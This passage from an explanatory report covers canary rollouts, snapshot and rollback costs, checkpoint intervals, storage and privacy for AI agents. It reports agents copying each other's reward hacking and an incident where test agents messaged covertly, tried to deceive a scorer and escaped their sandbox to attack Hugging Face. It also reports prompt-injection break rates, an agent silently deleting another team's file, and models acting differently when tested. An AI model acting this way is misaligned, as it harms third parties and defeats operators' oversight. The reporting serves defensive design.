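Some harm takes longer to appear than any reasonable canary lasts. An agent might mishandle invoices only at the end of the month, or delete photographs that nobody looks for until the holidays. After a full release, the operator has no users left on the old version to compare against. The operator can keep a small group on the old version for a few more weeks, although those users wait longer for improvements.

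A small trial can also miss failures that spread from agent to agent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents that could see each other's work. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one.

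Failures are not independent if agents copy each other's cheating. If an agent starts cheating on its own once in 1,000 tasks, a canary of 50 agents running one task each has about a 5% chance of including a cheat. A full release of 5,000 agents has about a 99% chance, and other agents may then copy the cheat. The canary would probably have shown neither the cheat nor its spread. To test for spread, an operator can plant a cheat in a separate trial group and count how many agents copy it.

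Removing the faulty version may not stop cheating from spreading. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty shared record, compared with 32% of agents that had only seen an empty record. Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection, since 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer turned it down. If canary and control agents share a workspace, the new version's cheats could therefore make the old version cheat too, which would hide the difference between them.

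Agents that are supposed to have no contact may still find a way to communicate. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents took a cybersecurity test in which each was supposed to work alone. According to Faisal, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board and looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Agents in the test also escaped their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

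### Attacks, unmeasured harm and artificial tests

A canary rollout can miss security vulnerabilities because it measures what happens during ordinary use. Attackers may not have targeted the new version yet, since they have little reason to write a prompt injection for a version that only 1% of people use. If no attack comes during the trial, the results will show no security failures, however vulnerable the new version is.

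In Gray Swan's tests, 15 different prompt injections had a 94.3% chance of breaking through the defences of Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL at least once, compared with 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A model that rarely cheats may still be vulnerable to prompt injection, because the models ranked quite differently on the two. An operator has to attack the new version on purpose before widening the release, and repeat this as attack methods change. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter told TechCrunch that attackers used to tell a model to ignore its instructions, but now write long passages that look like part of its normal context.

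A canary can also miss harm that occurs during the rollout if its metrics don't cover it. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent had to free up space in a cache that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. A canary that measured free disk space would record this as a success. So would one that surveyed the user who gave the task, because it was another team that lost the file.

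Google's model of the harm a canary can do covers only service availability and explicitly excludes incidents such as data leaks. For an agent, leaks and deletions may be the worst outcomes, so the operator needs to measure them directly. A harness can count deleted files, changes outside the project and messages to new recipients. These counts don't prove harm, since some tasks require many deletions, but a sudden difference between the canary and the control is a reason to investigate.

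An agent may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use. Claude Code's tests, for example, didn't reproduce users' idle sessions. A model might also recognise an imitation email server or invented files and act more carefully than it would with real ones. A canary has an advantage over a shadow run here because its tasks, files and consequences are real. The advantage shrinks if the operator gives the canary group extra warnings or closer supervision and then removes them for the full release.

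### Who should go first?

The people in a canary group bear a risk mainly for the benefit of everyone else, and there can be many of them even when the group is a small share of users. One per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025 would have been 5 million people.

| First group | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The company's staff | They can report faults quickly | Their work and their software may differ from the public's |
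| Volunteers | They have agreed to the risk | They are probably more skilled and careful than other users |
| Large customers | They often have backups and security staff | Many other people may depend on their systems |
| A random sample of users | They resemble everyone else | Many don't know that they are in a test |

A random sample gives the best measurements, but it also includes people with no backup who might lose their only copy of something. An operator can exclude them from the first stage, but will then learn less about users like them.

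A reasonable sequence is to start with staff who use the public version, continue with volunteers, and give the new version to a random sample only after it has passed both stages. OpenAI planned something similar after the GPT-4o update, with an extra "alpha" phase for users who opt in. CrowdStrike lets its customers choose how early they get an update, so a hospital can wait while a company with spare machines goes first. But if every customer waits for someone else, nobody finds the fault, and when an update fixes a security hole, customers who wait remain exposed.

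The first users of a new version should know that it is new, have a recent snapshot and be able to return to the old version with one command. These precautions don't protect people outside the canary group who never agreed to the trial, such as a colleague whose file the agent deletes or a customer who receives its mistaken email. In the early stages, the operator can therefore let the new version edit staged copies of files but require approval for messages, payments and changes to shared data. The trial then provides little evidence of how the agent would handle those actions without approval, so the operator should treat lifting the restriction as a new change with its own canary.

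## What do snapshots, rollbacks and canaries cost?

Snapshots don't have to slow an agent much. In published tests, the most efficient systems made tasks take about 1% to 3% longer, although saving all of a machine's memory at every step sometimes made them take more than three times as long. Snapshots also take up disk space and preserve secrets, rollbacks erase good work, and canary rollouts delay fixes.

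### Reading and writing files

Zhong and colleagues timed a program reading and writing a 1 GB file through YoloFS, which keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files. They used a 16-core server with a solid-state drive. The table compares the results with those for Ext4, a standard Linux filesystem without snapshots. It also includes BranchFS, a research filesystem for agents.

| Operation | Ext4 speed | YoloFS | OverlayFS | BranchFS |
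|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading in order, from the drive | 0.5 GB/s | Same | 1% faster | 3% slower |
| Reading in order, from memory | 2.5 GB/s | 1% faster | 23% slower | 62% slower |
| Writing in order | 0.9 GB/s | 2% slower | 15% slower | 85% slower |
| Reading at random, from the drive | 0.03 GB/s | 2% slower | Same | 17% slower |
| Reading at random, from memory | 2.3 GB/s | Same | 19% slower | 93% slower |
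| Writing at random | 0.8 GB/s | 1% slower | 12% slower | 84% slower |

Another test used a real programming job, building the Linux kernel and rebuilding it after each of a series of changes. YoloFS took as long as Ext4, plus 3.5 seconds at the end to move more than 100,000 staged files into the real folders. OverlayFS was 18% slower than YoloFS. BranchFS added over two minutes to a 20-second build, and a bug then stopped it.

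OverlayFS wasn't designed for frequent snapshots. Huang and colleagues stacked a new layer for each snapshot to imitate YoloFS, and after about 50 the list of layers was too long for the kernel. Reading unchanged data through 50 layers took about 5.7 milliseconds, compared with 1.3 without extra layers. An operator who uses OverlayFS with a single upper tree and discards it after each session avoids most of this slowdown.

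### Saving while the model is working

An agent does little on the machine while it waits for the model's next reply, so the harness can take a snapshot during the wait. If the save takes *s* seconds and the reply takes *w* seconds, the agent loses only:

delay = max(0, s − w)

If a save runs during a three-second reply, a one-second save adds no delay and a five-second save adds two seconds. A restore adds its full duration because the agent can't do anything else until it finishes.

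*Crab* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves an agent's state while the agent waits for the model's reply. After each step, Crab checks which files, programs and memory have changed and saves only what it needs to. It holds back the reply until the save is complete, so the agent can't take its next step without an up-to-date state to return to. In tests with three agents, the median reply took 1.8 to 3.7 seconds, while half of all saves finished within 0.1 seconds and 95% within 0.7. Between 70% and 87% of steps, such as reading a file, needed no save. The researchers labelled 2,063 steps by hand and found no change that Crab had missed.

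Hiding a save doesn't make the work disappear, because the drive still has to write the data. This matters when many agents share a server. The researchers ran 16 to 96 sandboxes on a 128-core server and crashed each task once. These are typical task times in seconds for Claude Code on Terminal-Bench:

| Sandboxes on the server | No crash and no saves | Crab | Full save at every step | No saves; restart after the crash |
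|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 107 | 108 | 107 | 160 |
| 32 | 106 | 108 | 146 | 166 |
| 64 | 111 | 111 | 340 | 169 |
| 96 | 126 | 127 | 476 | 201 |

Full snapshots added almost no time with 16 sandboxes, but with 64 or more they took longer than restarting the task after a crash. They are probably practical for someone running one agent on a good computer, but not for a company running a hundred agents on one server.

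Saving memory accounts for most of the time a snapshot takes. A ZFS snapshot of the files took no more than 22 milliseconds, whereas saving 1 GB of memory from each of 64 sandboxes at once took 47 seconds. On Terminal-Bench, many tasks depended on running programs, so only 28% to 42% finished correctly when just the files and the conversation were restored. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software, the same restore was enough for every task. An agent that only edits code can therefore use snapshots that leave out memory.

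*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) makes the saves themselves much faster. For each save, it keeps a frozen copy of the agent's working process, which shares unchanged memory with the live one, and starts a new layer for file changes. To restore, it creates a running process from the frozen copy and switches back to the old file layers. The tests used recorded SWE-bench runs in which the agent tried many approaches and repeatedly returned to earlier states, with about 26 saves and 28 restores per run.

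| System | Average save | Average restore | Time added to the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 11 ms, hidden behind the model's reply | 1.9 ms | 1% to 2% |
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 425 ms | 64% to 86% |
| CubeSandbox, a similar service | 840 ms | 644 ms | 74% to 104% |

The difference arises partly because DeltaBox restores only the agent's process and the task's files, while E2B and CubeSandbox restore a whole virtual machine. DeltaBox would not undo an agent's change to a file outside the task's folder.

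In tests by Guo and colleagues, Planarian, which can also undo database changes, took a snapshot after every tool call. On nine system-administration tasks from Terminal-Bench, it added 1% to completion time, compared with 20% for full snapshots. On 16 tasks from DevOps-Gym, a benchmark of software building and configuration, it added less than 3%, compared with 59%.

In another test, where the agent explored several branches of a task, full snapshots took ten times as long as Planarian's but lengthened the whole run by only 9%, because most of the extra time overlapped with waiting for slow model replies. The researchers point out that less of it would overlap with faster models. A slow snapshot method that adds little delay now may therefore add more later.

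A graphical desktop is harder to copy. Huang and colleagues tested TClone, which forks a live desktop, on an ordinary desktop PC with 32 GB of memory. It made copies up to 4.9 times faster than KVM, Linux's virtual-machine system, and up to 3.4 times faster than CRIU. Whole tasks ran up to 1.9 times faster than with KVM and up to 1.5 times faster than with CRIU. With those two systems, model calls took less than half of the total time, so the wait for the model was too short to cover the copying. Making 16 copies at once still took TClone about 10 seconds, compared with over 50 for CRIU. The comparison didn't include an agent working without copies, so it doesn't show how much TClone would slow one down.

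Each team tested its own system on its own choice of tasks and machines, so a 1% overhead in one paper isn't necessarily better than 3% in another.

Snapshots can also save time. Wu, Chang and colleagues examined a run in which an agent spent 17 of its 52 steps cleaning up its own mistakes, partly because a program kept running after repeated attempts to stop it. They estimated that rollbacks would have shortened the run from 434 to 307 seconds. In a second run, where the agent only had to move some files back, they estimated a saving of 27 seconds out of 918.

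### How often to save

Frequent saves take time, and infrequent ones lose more work when something goes wrong. The usual way to balance the two is a 1974 formula from Young, in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*:

interval = √(2 × snapshot time × mean time between failures)

Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, give a short derivation. Let T_c be the interval between saves, T_s the time each save takes, T_f the average time between failures and T_r the time a restore takes. The time lost per failure is:

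lost time = (T_f / T_c) × T_s + T_c / 2 + T_r

The first term is the time spent saving between two failures. The second is the work lost in a failure, which is on average half the interval between saves. Restore time is the same for any interval, so it doesn't affect which interval is best. The total is smallest when the first two terms are equal, and solving for the interval gives Young's formula.

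If a snapshot takes 2 seconds and failures come every 10 hours on average, the formula gives about 379 seconds, or just over 6 minutes.

| Interval | Time spent saving in 10 hours | Average work lost per failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 20 minutes | 0.5 minutes | 20.5 minutes |
| 6 minutes | 3.3 minutes | 3 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 0.7 minutes | 15 minutes | 15.7 minutes |
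| 2 hours | 0.2 minutes | 60 minutes | 60.2 minutes |

Snapshot time includes only the time that saving delays work. If most of the save happens while the agent waits for the model's reply, leaving a delay of only a hundredth of a second, the best interval between snapshots falls to about 27 seconds, and disk space becomes the limit.

Nobody knows the failure rate of most agents well, but the formula takes a square root, which reduces the effect of a wrong estimate. If failures are four times rarer than the operator assumed, the best interval is only twice as long as the one the operator chose, and the time lost to saving and repeated work is 25% above the minimum.

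A more serious problem is that the formula assumes someone notices each failure immediately. That is reasonable for a crashed server, but agents often keep running after doing damage, so several snapshots may contain the damage before anyone notices.

Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, worked out the consequences for scientific computing. If the operator keeps every snapshot, late detection leaves the best interval essentially unchanged, because the delay adds the same cost to each failure however often the machine saves. But if the operator keeps only the latest *k* snapshots, all of them may be bad. When detection delays follow an exponential distribution with mean *D*, the chance of this after an error is at most:

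e^(−(k − 1) × T_c / D)

With ten snapshots at 6-minute intervals and an average delay of one hour, the chance could be as high as 41%, but with 100 snapshots it is at most 0.005%. For an agent, the number of snapshots the operator keeps may matter more than the exact interval.

For slow detection, Saxena and colleagues instead recommend an interval slightly longer than the delay. This seems to be an artefact of their formula, which rounds the delay down to a whole number of intervals. When the interval is longer than the delay, the formula counts the delay as zero, although the agent still wastes that time. Aupy and colleagues' result is more convincing.

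They also consider checking the data just before a save, which guarantees a good return point if the check catches every error. An agent's harness could run a project's tests before marking a snapshot as good, but the tests wouldn't reveal that a folder of photographs was missing.

Agent errors also aren't spread evenly over time. An agent that reads files for an hour and then runs one deletion script needs a snapshot just before the script, not every 6 minutes. Inspect, an evaluation toolkit from the UK AISI, can save after a set number of agent turns instead of a set time, but that doesn't identify the risky commands either.

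### Disk space and memory

Snapshots on a copy-on-write filesystem take up more space as the live data changes. If programs overwrite 2% of the blocks on a full 500 GB disk each day, each daily snapshot retains up to 10 GB of old data, and fourteen retain up to 140 GB. The total is lower if programs overwrite the same blocks several times a day, because a daily snapshot keeps only the version from the moment it was taken. Hourly snapshots would keep more of the versions in between.

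A backup on another disk also needs a complete copy of the original. Microsoft's *Calculating Capacity Requirements*, an old guide to its backup software, gives this minimum:

storage = size of the data + daily changes × days kept

For the 500 GB disk, that is 640 GB. The daily change is the hardest part to predict. A Dell backup server that used this software set aside 2% of the data's size per day for files by default, but Dell's planning advice, *Estimating daily recovery point size, Determining retention range objectives*, assumed about 10%. At 10%, fourteen days of changes would need 700 GB, more than the disk holds. An agent that repeatedly rebuilds a large program could change even more, so measuring a typical week is better than relying on either figure.

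Snapshots that include memory can grow much faster than those that don't. Wu, Chang and colleagues' Terminal-Bench runs averaged 117 steps. If an agent's programs use 200 MB of memory and the harness saves all of it at each step, a task of that length produces over 23 GB. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, warns users in its documentation to expect storage to grow with the number of test runs, the number of snapshots and the size of each. Users have to delete old snapshots themselves.

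DeltaBox keeps frozen processes in memory so that it can restore them quickly. Without a limit, memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 checkpoints. DeltaBox can remove the least recently used processes and restore from disk instead, which takes about 9 milliseconds. It can also skip saves after commands that only read files, which made up 77% of checkpoints in one test, but a restore then has to repeat those commands.

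### Legitimate work lost in a rollback

Young's formula includes only the agent's lost time, but a full rollback also erases everything other people have done on the machine since the snapshot. If snapshots are six minutes apart and someone notices the damage after two hours, the rollback erases an average of about two hours and three minutes of work per person. For five people working on the same files, that is more than ten hours. Taking snapshots every minute would save only about two and a half minutes per person. Detecting the damage faster or restoring only the damaged files would save far more.

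### Copies of secrets and deleted data

A snapshot also preserves data that someone later deletes on purpose. Crabbox, a tool that runs commands on rented machines, warns users that its checkpoints may contain caches, logs and credentials. Users can delete most of these checkpoints, but not container snapshots on Cloudflare, a cloud platform. Those expire 30 days after their creation or last restore, so each restore keeps any captured password in storage for another 30 days. Crabbox tells users to replace any secret that such a snapshot may contain.

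Snapshots that include memory need more care than snapshots of files alone, because memory can hold readable copies of data that is encrypted on disk. For example, a password manager may encrypt its data on disk, but the passwords can be readable in memory while it is open.

Personal data causes a similar problem. Suppose that on 1 June a customer asks the car rental firm to erase her records. The firm deletes them from the live database, but they remain in its daily snapshots for another two weeks, and in a monthly backup from May, which the firm keeps for a year, until the following May. If the firm restores any of these copies, it also restores her records.

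The firm therefore needs a list of erasures, stored where a rollback can't remove it, so that staff can repeat them after each restore. It could instead encrypt each customer's records with a separate key and destroy the key on request, provided no snapshot contains that key. Keeping snapshots longer gives people more time to notice an agent's mistakes, but deleted data also survives longer. The firm can reduce this conflict by keeping long-term copies only of data that would be hard to replace.

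### Staff time

Staged changes are only useful if someone reviews them, and the review can take longer than answering the prompts that staging replaces. The kernel-building job ended with more than 100,000 staged files, too many for anyone to read through. Most were presumably produced by the build, so a useful review tool would have to group or hide routine files without hiding a deletion among them.

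Drills take longer but happen less often. In the rental firm's drill, getting a trial booking through took 3 hours and 10 minutes. Four people took part, so the drill used nearly 13 hours of paid work, not counting the time to correct the plan.

### Fixes that arrive late

A canary rollout also delays improvements. The staged release described earlier takes 11 days to reach everyone, and the average user waits about nine days.

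Suppose the old version damages files in 10 of the service's 10,000 daily tasks, and the new version fixes this. During the rollout, the old version damages files in about 91 tasks that would have been unharmed if the new version had been released to everyone immediately.

Releasing every fix to everyone at once is also risky. If one fix in 20 contains a fault that spoils 20% of tasks, and operators take a day to reverse it, immediate release spoils an average of 100 tasks per fix. The slow canary is hardly better in this case. A canary that gives the fix to 5% of users for one day does much less damage. The old fault damages about 10 tasks, and new faults spoil an average of 5 per fix. One day is enough here because a 20% failure rate would be obvious within 500 tasks, though so short a canary would miss a rare fault.

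Urgent fixes therefore need a shorter schedule than new features. This is especially true of security fixes, because attackers can study a published fix to find the hole it closes and then attack users who don't have the fix yet.

A trial also uses extra computing. In a shadow run, both versions of the agent make model calls, so shadowing every task could roughly double the model bill during the trial.

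### Does easy undo make people supervise less?

If one click can reverse a mistake, a user has less reason to read what the agent is about to do. The user may then also stop reading about actions that can't be reversed, such as sending an email. For agents, this is a conjecture supported only by indirect evidence.

Some designers expect people to supervise less. YoloFS leaves most of the checking until the end, and Cline's makers recommend checkpoints to people who turn on automatic approval. Neither example shows that undo made anyone careless.

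The TaskVM study doesn't settle the question either. Participants trusted the agent more when using TaskVM than when using a chat window, but they corrected it equally well with both.

Users may also provide little supervision to begin with. In Anthropic's test of approval prompts, only 13.6% of people refused a dangerous command. Even if users stop checking altogether, undo reduces lasting harm as long as it reverses a larger share of harmful actions than they would have stopped. For example, if undo fully reversed 600 of 1,000 dangerous commands, 400 would do lasting harm with nobody checking, compared with 864 if users refused 13.6% of them and had no undo.

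This calculation doesn't help with messages, payments and leaked secrets. Undo reverses few or none of these, so any drop in the user's attention adds to the harm. A harness can ask for approval only before such actions, so that the user sees fewer prompts and each one matters more.

Researchers could test the conjecture with an experiment like Anthropic's. They could give half of the testers a working undo button, slip a harmful email into everyone's prompts, and compare how many people in each group refuse to send it.
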